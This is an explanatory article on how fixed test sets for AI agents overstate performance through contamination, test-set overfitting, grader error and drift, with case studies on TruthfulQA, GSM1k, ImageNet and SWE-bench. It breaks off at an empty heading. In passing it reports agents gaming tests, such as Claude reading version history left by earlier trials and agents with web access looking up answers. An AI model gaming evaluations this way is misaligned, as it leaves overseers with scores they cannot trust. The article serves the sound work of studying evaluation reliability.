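# Benchmark inflation and distribution drift in fixed evaluation sets for AI agents

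## What is a golden dataset, and what does its score estimate?

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in several steps using tools, such as a customer database or a web browser. Its behaviour varies from run to run, and a change that fixes one fault can easily cause another. Teams that build agents therefore need a routine way to tell whether a new version is better than the old one. Many use a golden dataset, which is a curated, fixed set of test inputs with agreed answers or grading rules. They run each version of the system on the dataset, and the score is the share of cases that pass.

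A team reads that score as a forecast of how the agent will do with real users, but the forecast can be too high for two reasons. The agent may have had some exposure to the test, so that it does better there than on new cases of the same kind. Or real use may have drifted away from the cases in the test. Telling the two apart takes some definitions and a little algebra, which we illustrate with an agent that answers an online shop's customers, looks up their orders and issues refunds.

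### How teams build and use golden datasets

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends starting early, with 20 to 50 simple tasks taken from real failures. The obvious sources are the bug tracker, the support queue, and whatever the developers already check by hand before a release. *Golden dataset evaluation*, a guide from Langfuse, which sells logging and testing software, describes the next step. Someone copies a logged request and the system's reply into the dataset, and a domain expert corrects the reply until it can serve as the reference. Teams without a live product can instead have experts write the outputs they want for a few dozen example inputs, as described in OpenAI's *How evals drive the next chapter in AI for businesses* (2025).

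Each case also needs a grader, which is the program, model or person that decides whether an output passes. In one example from Anthropic's guide, an agent handles a refund for a frustrated customer. Code checks that the ticket is resolved and the refund processed, and searches the log for an identity check, a refund of at most 100 and a confirmation message. A second language model uses a rubric to judge whether the agent showed empathy, explained the outcome clearly and followed the policy it had looked up. The conversation must also end within ten turns. Human graders are slow and expensive, so they mainly check that the model grader agrees with experts.

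An agent may pass a case on one run and fail it on the next, so teams run several trials per case. An agent that succeeds in 75% of single trials will succeed three times in a row only about 42% of the time (0.75³), and the second figure may matter more for a customer-facing product.

Teams can then use the score to decide whether to release a change. Anthropic recommends running the automated tests on every change to the agent and every model upgrade. Some sets contain tasks that the agent still mostly fails, and these show progress. Others, called regression suites, contain tasks that it already handles; the pass rate there should stay near 100%, and a drop means that something broke. In Langfuse's version, a proposed code change automatically triggers a run on some tens to low hundreds of items, and the change fails if there is a regression. OpenAI's *Evaluation best practices* gives example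 thresholds, such as at least 70% positively rated answers for a system that answers questions about documents.

### The score as an estimate

Write $f$ for the agent, $x_1,\dots,x_n$ for the test inputs, $y_i$ for the agreed answer or rule that goes with $x_i$, and $g$ for the grader, which returns 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The score is an average over frozen items:

$$S(f)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g\big(f(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

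The team wants to know something else, namely the agent's expected performance on live traffic, meaning the requests that real users send to the deployed system in a given period $t$:

$$V_t(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_t}\big[c\big(f(x),\,y\big)\big]$$

Here $P_t$ is the distribution of requests in period $t$, each paired with its correct answer for that period, and $c$ is the verdict of an error-free grader. The agent uses the tools and web pages as they exist in period $t$. The first formula does not depend on $t$.

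*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) gives sufficient conditions for a test score to estimate performance on the distribution the test items came from. In the textbook case, the items are independent of the model, they are independent draws from one fixed distribution, and there are enough of them. Weaker conditions can also suffice. For instance, some tuning against the test is tolerable, but it widens the error bounds. For a release decision, the items have to come from $P_t$, the distribution of live traffic, which changes over time. The textbook case also assumes that the answer key and the grading are correct, which an agent team cannot take for granted. In practice, then, the score estimates live performance only if the items are a fair sample of current traffic, the agreed answers are still right, the grader is sound, and the system has had no exposure to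 the items.

The size of the dataset also matters. If the true pass rate is 80%, chance alone can move the score by about 11 percentage points in either direction on 50 items, and by about 2.5 on 1,000 (95% intervals). *New Report: Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a particular set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. Its margins of error are larger for generalized accuracy, and some pairs of models differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A team may therefore be quite sure that version B beats version A on its 50 cases but have little evidence that B would do so on the next 50.

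Adding more items of the same kind solves only this problem. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity* points out that a larger pool makes the estimate of performance on the test's own distribution more precise but does not connect that distribution to deployment conditions.

### How each condition fails

A test set can be an unfair sample of live traffic from the start or become one later. *Initial mismatch* is a difference between the two that already existed when the team built the set, so it is not drift. For example, the shop's developers wrote every test request in tidy English, but a third of the customers write in Spanish. *Input drift* is a change over time in what users ask for or how they ask it. For example, the shop starts to sell phones, and questions about SIM cards, which no test case covers, become common. Langfuse warns, without giving figures, that a set assembled in January describes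 January's traffic and that users ask different things by July.

The standard advice deliberately creates some mismatch between the test set and production traffic. A set made of past failures is good for catching repeat failures, but it over-represents hard and unusual requests, so its pass rate is a poor guide to how the agent performs for the average customer. Langfuse recommends removing near-duplicates and keeping the hardest one or two variants. This is sensible for coverage, but it also distorts the proportions. If a fifth of customers ask where their parcel is, a representative sample would contain that question many times. OpenAI, by contrast, lists test sets that do not reproduce production traffic patterns as a mistake to avoid. A plain pass rate does not correct for the mismatch, but a team can do so by weighting each item by the share of traffic it represents.

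*Answer drift* is a change over time in which answer to a request is correct or wanted. For example, if a shop shortens its return window from 30 days to 14, an answer key that hasn't been updated still marks accepting a return on day 20 as correct. *Environment drift* is a change in the websites, tools or interfaces that the agent must work with. The answer may stay the same while the steps to reach it change. For example, if the payment provider adds a mandatory field to its refund form, an agent that passes a test using the old form can no longer issue refunds.

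*Grader error* is a wrong verdict on an output, caused by a fault in the grading program, a model grader's misjudgment or an answer key that was wrong from the start. For example, a grader that expects "€20.00" may fail an agent that correctly refunds "20 euros".

Such errors are common even in well-known tests. τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated airline and retail customers, checks whether the database ends in the right state and, for some tasks, whether the reply contains a required text. Some requests, such as a refund that policy forbids, should leave the database unchanged, so an agent can pass by doing nothing. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that a do-nothing agent passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. Princeton's agent leaderboard, in *Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, original)*, acknowledges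 grading or specification problems in 24 of the 50 airline tasks. Its companion page, *Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, clean)*, mentions answer keys with wrong passenger details and keys that include flight cancellations the policy forbids.

The same benchmark also erred in the other direction, by understating one agent's accuracy. Its grader runs only when a conversation ends in a recognised way, such as a transfer to a human. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) describes a general-purpose agent whose conversations often ended in other ways, so the grader never ran. Proper grading raised its accuracy on 41 tasks from 0.30 to 0.43. However, most of that gain came from tasks that an agent can pass by leaving the database unchanged, so the fix also introduced more of the opposite error.

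**No exposure.** *Contamination* is the presence of test items or their solutions in a model's training data. For example, the shop's test conversations sat in a public code repository, and the next model the team tries was trained on them. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) notes that the test may then measure memory of the correct answers instead of skill. *Test-set overfitting* occurs when repeated tuning against a particular test set produces gains that do not carry over to new items from the same distribution, and it can happen without a leak. For example, the team rewrites the agent's instructions forty times, keeps every wording that raises the score, and ends up with instructions that suit its 80 test cases better than any others.

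Test material can also reach an agent through its instructions or working environment. The *TAU-bench Airline* leaderboard removed one agent's results in December 2025 because the worked examples given to the agent included test items. Anthropic saw Claude gain an unfair advantage on some internal tasks by reading the version history left by earlier trials.

### Benchmark inflation and the wider gap

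*Benchmark Inflation* (Haimes, Wenner and colleagues, 2024) measures the effect of exposure as benchmark inflation, which is the score on a public test minus the score on a holdout, in percentage points. The holdout's items come from the same distribution as the public test's, but nobody who develops the system has seen them. An agent that scores 90% on the public test and 84% on the holdout has an inflation of 6 points.

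Most published tests have no holdout, so Haimes and colleagues built one afterward, called a retro-holdout, and used statistical checks to test whether it could have come from the same source as the original. One check required models trained before the original test appeared to score about the same on both sets. They then measured inflation of up to 16 points. Without such checks, a lower score on new items proves little about exposure. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, rebuilt two image-recognition tests as faithfully as they could and saw accuracy fall, but attributed the fall mainly to slightly harder images. They divided the score difference into the effects of tuning on the old test, a different distribution, and chance.

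A similar split works for a golden dataset. Let $S^*$ be the score that a faultless grader would have given the same outputs by the standards of the day the team built the set. Let $A$ be the agent's expected performance on new items from the same source as the test, and $V_0$ the performance that today's agent would have had on live traffic, with the tools and correct answers of that day. Then

$$S-V_t=(S-S^*)+(S^*-A)+(A-V_0)+(V_0-V_t)$$

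The first bracket is grader error. The second combines the effect of exposure with chance in which items were sampled, the third is initial mismatch, and the fourth is drift of all three kinds. Benchmark inflation captures only the second, because the test and holdout share a source and a grader, so the other errors affect both scores about equally and largely cancel in the subtraction. Suppose that the agent with 90% on the test and 84% on the holdout satisfies 70% of this month's customers. The test score is 20 points above the satisfaction rate, and inflation accounts for 6 of them. A perfectly secret test would have inflation near zero, but its score could still be far from the current satisfaction rate because its items can go out of date.

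The errors also differ in direction. Contamination and test-set overfitting raise a score, but grader error can raise or lower it, and the downward errors are not small. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) found that 15.3% of the audited "fail" verdicts across five benchmarks were wrong, because the grader missed a valid solution or the task was broken. The audit covered only failures, so it doesn't show how many passes were undeserved. In an extreme case that Anthropic reports, Claude Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research, rose from 42% to 95% after the grading and tasks were fixed and the model was run in a less restrictive setup.

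Drift and initial mismatch can also make the score too high or too low. The old score is too high if customers move towards requests that the agent handles badly, and too low if they move towards easy ones. A set made of past failures usually gives too low a score. The effect of answer drift depends on the agent. An agent that still follows the 30-day return rule passes the outdated case but misinforms the customer, while one that correctly follows the new rule fails the case. Errors in opposite directions can cancel, so a score may match live performance for a while by accident. Fixing a too-strict grader would then make the score a worse forecast.

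## How much do scores on published tests overstate performance?

In the best-known studies that rebuilt a test to measure benchmark inflation, estimates range from about zero to 16 percentage points, partly because the rebuilt tests differed in how closely they matched the originals. The studies used models from 2024 or earlier, so the effect may be different for today's models.

### Rebuilding TruthfulQA

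The 16-point figure comes from Haimes and colleagues, who worked with TruthfulQA, a test of whether language models repeat common false beliefs. Its questions are sorted into 31 categories, such as health and advertising, and into an adversarial and a non-adversarial type. The adversarial questions were chosen by running a version of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, on draft questions and discarding the ones it answered correctly. That version is no longer available, so nobody could have rebuilt this type faithfully. Haimes and colleagues therefore used only the non-adversarial type and released a finished set for one category, misconceptions.

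They wrote the new questions by hand, without language models, so that no model's habits could influence the text. Their guide tells the writer to base each new question on an old one, drawn at random without replacement, and to stay close to its topic and sentence structure. The new set should also share the old one's patterns. Many TruthfulQA questions begin with "What", the United States comes up far more often than any other country, and "I have no comment" is almost always correct where it is an option. The new set should even include errors like those in the original, and it may not refer to events or discoveries later than the original's release.

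The set then had to pass four similarity tests. Each test assumes that the old and new questions come from the same source, and the set fails if any test rejects that assumption at the 5% level.

| Test | Result | If the sets match |
|---|---|---|
| Three models older than TruthfulQA answer both sets | Accuracy differs by 1.2, 1.3 and 3.3 points | About 0 |
| BERT, a small language model trained to tell the sets apart, sorts questions held back from its training | 53.7% correct | 50% |
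| People look for the one new question among three | 31.3% correct | 33.3% |
| A permutation test compares how closely the questions within each set resemble each other in meaning | p-value of 6.7% | Above 5% |

A pass does not show that there is no difference, because the test may have had too little data to detect one. For two of the three older models, the margin of error on the difference in accuracy was 7 to 8 points, so a moderate difference in difficulty could have gone undetected. The result of the fourth test was also close to the cut-off.

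After building the matched set, the team scored twenty models on both versions. They gave each model a question with its answer options and asked it to repeat one option exactly. If it didn't, they asked for the option's number or letter instead. They asked each question at least five times, rotating the order of the options so that position would not decide the result, and stopped once one option led every other by three answers.

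GPT-3.5 scored 13.1 points higher on the public questions than on the new ones. The gap was 11.1 points for GPT-4 and 8.5 for Mistral 7B, a small model with downloadable weights. The largest gap for any model was 16 points. In an earlier version of the study, Haimes and colleagues tested 16 models and found gaps of up to 10 points.

The check that the old and new questions are equally difficult is the weakest step in inferring exposure from the gap in scores. It could only use models that predate TruthfulQA, and these are poor at the task. Haimes and colleagues compare the problem to giving a primary school pupil two mathematics exams, one of which contains university material. The pupil would score about the same on both, although one exam is clearly harder. They tried to improve the old models' performance by showing them example questions, letting them choose several answers and adding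 a helpful prompt, but this only reduces the problem. Suppose TruthfulQA used the best-known misconceptions and left more obscure ones for the new questions. GPT-4 would then do worse on the new questions even if it had never seen the old ones, while a weak model that mostly guesses would score about the same on both.

The result covers only one category of one test. That is enough to show that sizeable inflation can occur, which is what the team set out to do, but not to estimate its typical size.

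A gap also isn't proof that a developer meant to inflate a score. TruthfulQA was on the public web, so a developer who collected training text there could have included it without noticing. Haimes and colleagues nevertheless conclude that developers will game evaluations without oversight. They also compared their gaps with results from an earlier memorisation experiment by Deng and colleagues, who hid one wrong answer option in each TruthfulQA question and had models fill it in. ChatGPT reproduced the hidden text word for word in 10% of cases, GPT-4 in 12% and Mistral 7B in 15%, which is good evidence that the test was in the training data of all three. However, Mistral 7B reproduced the most text and had the smallest gap of the three. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but these results show no sign that the amount a model memorised predicts how much its score rose.

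### Rebuilding a mathematics test

A larger project found far less inflation in the strongest models. GSM8k is a public OpenAI set of about 8,500 word problems that need only basic arithmetic. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) describe a private counterpart called GSM1k. Their employer, the data company Scale AI, paid people about $180,000 to write, solve and check the new problems, again without language models. Each writer saw three GSM8k problems and had to invent one that took a given number of steps. A second person solved the new problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded it if the two answers differed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,419 passed that check. The team then removed more problems after further audits and to match the size of the answers to those in GSM8k, which left 1,205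 in the final version.

Tests with people were the main check that GSM1k matches GSM8k. Crowdworkers shown four GSM8k problems and one GSM1k problem picked out the GSM1k problem 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, another group solved an average of 4.1 GSM8k problems or 4.4 GSM1k problems, so GSM1k may be slightly easier. If so, the measured gaps slightly understate the true inflation. Two language models that predate GSM8k also did about equally well on both sets.

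The first version of the paper reported drops of up to 13 points, but the final version puts the maximum at 8. Several families of smaller models, such as Microsoft's Phi and most of Mistral's, lost accuracy at almost every size. The leading models of the time lost almost no accuracy. GPT-4o scored 93.1% on the old set and 92.9% on the new one, and GPT-4 scored 1.2 points higher on the new set.

These gaps depend on how the testers put the question. The standard prompt included five worked examples from GSM8k's training problems. In a second run, the team used worked examples from elsewhere and a different answer format, and some gaps changed a great deal (all figures in the table are percentages or percentage points, with gaps computed before rounding):

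| Model | GSM8k, standard prompt | GSM1k, standard prompt | Gap, standard prompt | Gap, other prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7 | 35.7 | 8.0 | 5.8 |
| Math-Shepherd (Mistral 7B) | 82.6 | 75.4 | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2 | 69.0 | 6.2 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (April 2024) | 89.7 | 89.2 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| DeepSeek-Math 7B | 18.7 | 21.7 | −3.1 | 6.4 |

DeepSeek-Math is the clearest example of how formatting failures can hide inflation. Under the standard prompt it appeared to have no inflation, but it also scored only 18.7% on the old problems, against 76% with the second prompt. The grading program marked answers in an unexpected format as wrong, which probably explains most of that difference. Formatting failures lower scores on both the old and new problems, which leaves little room for a gap between them. Gemini 1.5 Pro had a small but statistically significant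 gap under the second prompt, so the near-zero result for leading models was not entirely uniform.

The strongest models may have lost so little because their developers filtered the training data more carefully, or because a model that can do the arithmetic gains nothing from having seen the problem before. Zhang, Da and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap, and it would be odd for the company to clean the data for that model alone.

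This may also explain why GPT-4 had an 11-point gap on TruthfulQA and none on GSM8k. A capable model can work out the answer to a new word problem, but it can't tell whether a popular belief is false if it has never come across the facts, so having seen the question before helps more on TruthfulQA. However, the two studies matched their sets in different ways, and no one has run the comparison that would isolate this cause.

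Even for the models that did lose accuracy, contamination explains only part of the loss. The GSM1k team measured the probability each model assigned to the text of the GSM8k test problems, since models usually assign higher probabilities to text they were trained on. Models that assigned higher probabilities tended to have larger gaps, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest gaps but assigned the text a relatively low probability. Llemma, a family of models with public training data, had hardly any gap even though that data included a few of the test problems. The team suggests that developers can also fit a test indirectly, by collecting training problems that resemble it or by keeping whichever version of a model scores best on it.

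Haimes and colleagues object that GSM1k does not meet their standard. They ran two of their tests on 50 published GSM1k problems and the GSM8k test set. BERT could tell the two sets apart slightly but significantly better than chance, and the test of meaning gave a p-value of 3%, below the 5% cut-off. This is a fair point about rigour, but it rests on 50 of more than a thousand problems and leaves open whether the difference matters. BERT may have picked up on names or settings that do not make a problem harder, and the timed test with people gives no reason to think that the new problems are harder. The human results suggest that any remaining mismatch in difficulty would lead GSM1k to understate inflation.

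### How a careful copy came out harder

The most instructive mismatch comes from image recognition. Researchers had compared their models on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two collections of labelled pictures, for almost ten years, often adjusting the models to the same test images. If repeated tuning inflates scores, it should have done so here. Accuracy fell on the versions that Recht and colleagues rebuilt, by 3 to 15 points for CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 for ImageNet.

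The team blamed harder images instead of tuning mainly because later models lost less accuracy on the new images. Later models came out of more rounds of tuning, so they should have lost more if tuning were the cause. Each point of accuracy gained on the old test came with a gain of about 1.1 points on the new ImageNet set and 1.7 on the new CIFAR-10 set. As the team acknowledges, this does not rule out a form of overfitting that lowers every model's accuracy by the same amount.

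They also showed how much the scores depended on the choice of images. For the new ImageNet set, they collected candidate pictures from Flickr and showed each one to at least ten crowdworkers, who marked whether it contained a given object, such as a goldfish. The share of workers who said yes is the picture's *selection frequency*, and pictures with a high selection frequency are easier for models too. From the same pool, they built three test sets, all with correct labels. Compared with the original ImageNet test, models scored on average 2.1 points higher on the set with the most frequently selected pictures, 3.2 points lower on the set that required only a selection frequency of at least 0.7, and 11.8 points lower on the set that matched the original's distribution of selection frequencies as closely as possible.

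The copy that looked fairest gave the largest drop. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) traced much of this drop to the matching. Ten workers give only a rough estimate of how recognisable a picture is. The makers of ImageNet had already filtered their pictures for quality, while the Flickr pool contained many poor ones. A Flickr picture with a high rating was therefore more likely than an ImageNet picture with the same rating to be a mediocre one that its ten workers had happened to overrate.

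Engstrom and colleagues illustrate this with two piles of coins. One contains rigged coins that always land heads, and the other contains fair coins. Someone flips every coin ten times and keeps the fair coins that came up heads each time, about one in a thousand. These have the same record as the rigged coins, but they are still fair, and in another ten flips they would average five heads.

A simple model gives the size of the effect. Let $s$ be a picture's true selection frequency and $n$ the number of workers who judge it. Suppose that $s$ follows a Beta$(\alpha,\beta)$ distribution in the candidate pool and a Beta$(\alpha+1,\beta)$ distribution, which leans towards higher values, in the original test. The matched set then has the distribution

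$$\frac{n}{n+\alpha+\beta}\,p_{\text{original}}(s)+\frac{\alpha+\beta}{n+\alpha+\beta}\,p_{\text{pool}}(s)$$

With $\alpha=\beta=2$ and ten workers, 29% of the "matched" set still looks like the unfiltered pool. With forty workers the share is 9%, and it approaches zero as the number of workers grows.

Engstrom and colleagues had forty new workers judge each picture. Recht and colleagues had measured an average selection frequency of 71% for the old test and 73% for the new one. The new measurements were 85.2% and 80.7%, so the new test was harder after all. After correcting for this, Engstrom and colleagues could explain about 8 points of an 11.7-point drop. The remaining 3.6 points, give or take 1.5, could come from overfitting or any other difference between the sets, and the data cannot separate these.

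A rebuilt test therefore measures inflation only if its distribution matches the original's, and even a careful team may not notice a mismatch. Suppose the online shop's developers suspect that their agent has overfitted to their golden dataset, so they write a new test from recent support tickets, most of which are hard. One colleague rates each ticket's difficulty, and they choose tickets so that the ratings match those of the old set. Some tickets rated "easy" will be hard ones that the colleague misjudged. The agent scores lower on this harder set, and the developers conclude that it had overfitted to the old one.

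The remedy is to check the match with ratings that were not used in the selection. When Engstrom and colleagues repeated the matching with five workers' judgments per picture and set the rest aside, those five judgments overestimated the average selection frequency by 2 to 3 points. The retro-holdout method has a related weakness. Writers revise their questions until the set passes the similarity tests, so a set revised many times may suit those particular tests better than it matches the original.

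### Do rankings survive?

Many users of a test care more about which model is better than about the score. If every model's score is too high by the same amount, the ranking is still right.

The ranking of models held up well on the image tests. Recht and colleagues found that AlexNet, the oldest well-known network in their ImageNet comparison, placed 64th on both the old and new tests. The model in first place on the old test fell to third and the one in fourth rose to first, but the two had the same accuracy on the new images to one decimal place. None of the CIFAR-10 models listed in their summary moved by more than two places.

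They offer a simple model of how this can happen, which they present only as an illustration. Suppose that model $j$ has a single level of skill $s_j$, and that the difficulty $\tau$ of the test items is normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. Let the model answer an item correctly with probability $\Phi(s_j-\tau)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Its expected accuracy is then

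$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{s_j-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right)$$

This rises with $s_j$ whatever the values of $\mu$ and $\sigma$, so a harder test lowers all the scores but doesn't change their order, apart from chance. This assumes that models differ only in skill. Contamination violates that assumption, because a model that has seen the items gains an advantage on them over other models.

In the GSM1k results, Math-Shepherd beat Claude 3 Opus on the public problems, 82.6% to 80.2%, but lost to it on the private ones, 75.4% to 82.4%. Someone who picked Math-Shepherd, the smaller model, for its 2.4-point lead would have chosen a model that was 7 points worse on new problems. Large differences between models were reliable, since no gap between public and private scores exceeded 8 points and scores ranged from about 1% to 93%. In the TruthfulQA study, GPT-3.5's gap was 4.6 points larger than Mistral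 7B's, so if GPT-3.5 had led by less than that on the public questions, it would have lost its lead on the new ones.

Rankings are fairly reliable when the models have had similar exposure to the test, but unreliable when models from different developers have close scores. Contamination is less of a problem for a team that changes only its agent's instructions, because both versions use the same underlying model and therefore the same training data.

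### Comparing items from before and after the cutoff

Rebuilding a test by hand is expensive, so researchers often compare a language model's accuracy on items from before its training cutoff, the date its training data ends, with its accuracy on later items. A drop after the cutoff suggests that the older items, or close copies of them, were in the training data. This method needs no new questions and works on any test with dated items. One such test is LiveCodeBench, a set of programming contest problems on which earlier work found a clear drop.

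*Test of Time* (Zhang, Dev and colleagues, 2025; appeared at a major language-processing conference in July 2026) shows that the drop depends heavily on the wording of the questions. The researchers collected mathematics and physics papers from a 26-month period and used a language model to turn theorems from them into 1,643 questions, each with a single correct answer. Across eight models from four developers, accuracy was on average 2.2 points higher for papers from after the cutoff (95% confidence interval 0.6 to 3.8).

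They then made fill-in-the-blank questions from the abstracts of 400 of the same papers, and a small decline appeared. Three models scored 0.7, 1.5 and 2.3 points lower after the cutoff, as graded by a language model. For three other models and an earlier collection of papers, the declines were 3.5 to 5.3 points. Changing the questions can also weaken a decline. GPT-4 and GPT-4o had both shown declines on LiveCodeBench, but these were no longer clear after a language model reworded the problems so that the original solutions still worked. On questions about dated events from Wikipedia, rewording shrank GPT-4o mini's decline from 7.6 points to 5.0 and turned GPT-4's decline of 1.0 into a rise of 2.8.

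To investigate the cause, the team used OLMo 2, whose training data is public. They chose 40 papers known to be in that data and estimated which of 10,000 training documents had most influenced each of the model's answers. The source paper ranked first for 77.5% of the fill-in-the-blank questions, but for only 17.5% of the questions written by a language model. Although the sample is small, the difference is large.

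Zhang, Dev and colleagues conclude that a flat line does not prove the absence of contamination. They are right, but the result is less worrying for benchmark inflation. A model may have read a paper in training and still get no help from it when the question looks nothing like the text. In that case, contamination does not inflate the score, which may be sound.

The more serious problem is that old and new items can differ for reasons unrelated to training. The team suggests that recent papers may contain more trivial results, which would make the later questions easier and could hide a real decline. With questions about events, a decline may only mean that the model doesn't know the news, which is a real limitation and not a sign of an inflated score. If the subject matter changes over time, the comparison mixes the effects of exposure and drift, which someone with an ageing golden dataset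 most needs to tell apart. Comparing by date avoids the work of writing a matched test, but the old and new items still have to be comparable.

### Evidence on newer models

The gaps above were measured on models that are now several generations old, but later work still relies on them. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (August 2026) cites the 8-point drop on GSM1k as direct proof that overlap between training and test data can produce high scores. The GSM1k study drew a weaker conclusion, since it found other causes besides overlap and almost no drop in the best models of 2024.

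Some 2026 papers test newer models, but they don't directly measure benchmark inflation. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) applies the hidden-answer method of Deng and colleagues to Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. All three correctly guessed the hidden parts far more often on existing tests than on newly generated ones. This suggests that newer models' training data still includes the public tests. We can't infer from this how many points the models gained, and in the TruthfulQA study the models that guessed more hidden parts did not have larger gaps.

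A second approach compares public scores with scores on fresh private questions. In *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat On Evaluation?*, a 2026 conference paper, Liang, Yu and colleagues generate a new private test every six months from recent research papers and publish it after use. They subtract a model's private score from its score on a public test in the same field, divide by the average of the two, and treat a high value as a sign that the public score is unreliable. But on the private test a model puts shuffled sentences in order, fills in missing ones or chooses the passage that comes next, while on a public mathematics test it solves problems. A model that scores 90% on word problems and 45% on shuffled sentences may have seen the word problems before, or the second task may just be harder for it. In the ImageNet episode, noise in matching pictures of the same objects produced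 an 8-point difference, so a difference between two kinds of task can't count as a measurement of inflation. The comparison is more useful for spotting models that stand out from others on the same pair of tests.

Some studies also still compare results by date. *SoundnessBench* (2026) uses submissions to a machine-learning conference to test whether models can tell sound research proposals from weak ones. Models tended to judge the proposals too favourably. To check whether prior exposure to the submissions contributed, the researchers separately analysed 2026 submissions and models with documented cutoffs before September 2025, and found about the same tendency. They describe this analysis as reducing the risk of contamination rather than eliminating it, which is about as much as the method can support.

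An agent with web access can also look up answers during a test, and *Autonomous Research Agents* reports that this raises scores even on tests that were clean when their makers built them. This can happen with items newer than the model's training data, so comparing scores on items from before and after the training cutoff could miss the problem completely. A private holdout would reveal it, as long as its answers were not online.

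## How did the main tests for coding agents lose touch with coding work?

A score can also mislead because the grading is faulty or because the tasks differ from real work. SWE-bench, a family of tests for AI agents that read and change a software project's code, has both problems as well as contamination. OpenAI introduced a checked version of SWE-bench in August 2024, dropped it in favor of a harder version in February 2026, and withdrew support for that one in July.

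### How a SWE-bench task works

The tasks come from GitHub, a website where programmers store and discuss the code of shared projects. Someone reports a bug or requests a feature in a post called an issue. A programmer then proposes a code change, called a pull request, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it into the code. The pull request often includes tests, which are small programs that check whether the new code works.

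Each SWE-bench task uses an issue that programmers have already resolved and the code as it was before their fix. The agent receives the code and the text of the issue, but not the tests, and writes a change, called a patch. The grader then runs two sets of tests. The first set fails on the old code and should pass if the patch resolves the issue. The second set passed both before and after the programmers' fix, and is used to check whether the patch breaks anything else. The agent succeeds only if every test passes. *UTBoost* (2025), which examined the benchmark's grading, reports that the original 2023 version has 2,294 tasks from 12 Python projects.

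SWE-bench uses these tests to grade any patch an agent might write, automatically and at low cost. But programmers wrote each test to check one particular change, in a project where maintainers would also read the code and ask questions. When the tests are used alone, a good patch may fail because it differs from the programmer's original fix, known as the gold patch, and a bad patch may pass because the tests don't check for its mistake.

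OpenAI tried to remove the unfair tasks by having 93 professional developers review 1,699 tasks, with three reviewers per task. It kept 500 and released them as SWE-bench Verified (OpenAI, *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, 2024). Companies soon put its scores in launch posts, sales presentations and plans for adopting AI (Ganhotra, *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, 2026).

### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

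Progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed by early 2026, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks caused the remaining failures. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that o3, one of its older models, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any flaw they reported.

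The engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. For example, one task was to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The tests import a function by the name its original programmer chose, `get_annotation`. That name does not appear in the issue, so an agent that solves the problem with a differently named function fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that was not in the task description. One pull request had fixed three bugs in a mathematical function, but the task described only one of them, and agents that fixed it correctly failed the tests for the other two. A further 5.1% of the tasks had other problems.

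OpenAI audited only the 138 tasks that o3 kept failing, and unfair tests are one reason for repeated failure. The 59.4% is therefore 82 tasks, or 16% of the full set of 500. The other 362 probably include fewer tasks that reject correct solutions, since o3 solved them regularly, but the audit doesn't show how many accept wrong ones.

Even 82 flawed tasks matter when scores are this high. A model that solved every task except these would score 83.6%, less than three points above the best score at the time. It could score higher only by passing flawed tasks, which it could do by remembering the original fix.

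OpenAI saw signs of contamination in its own model. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue did not clearly request. In its written reasoning, the model noted that this parameter had appeared around version 4.1 of Django, the software project the task came from. Strict tests therefore favor models that have seen the fix, because other models may write equally good code and fail for using a different name.

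To look for contamination more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns, adapting its approach to their replies. Another model checked that GPT-5 had not given away the answer. GPT-5.2 reproduced a gold patch from a short hint. Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and function that one fix had changed and quoted a programmer's comment from it word for word. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of an issue and its fix, including line numbers, from only the task's ID.

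This is strong evidence that all three models had seen some of the tasks or their fixes in training. OpenAI did not report how many tasks each model remembered or how many points this added to its score. OpenAI says that exposed models are more likely to succeed, but it published only individual cases as evidence. Without a holdout, the audit can't measure benchmark inflation. OpenAI nevertheless stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended the public part of SWE-bench Pro.

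### Why it withdrew its support for SWE-bench Pro

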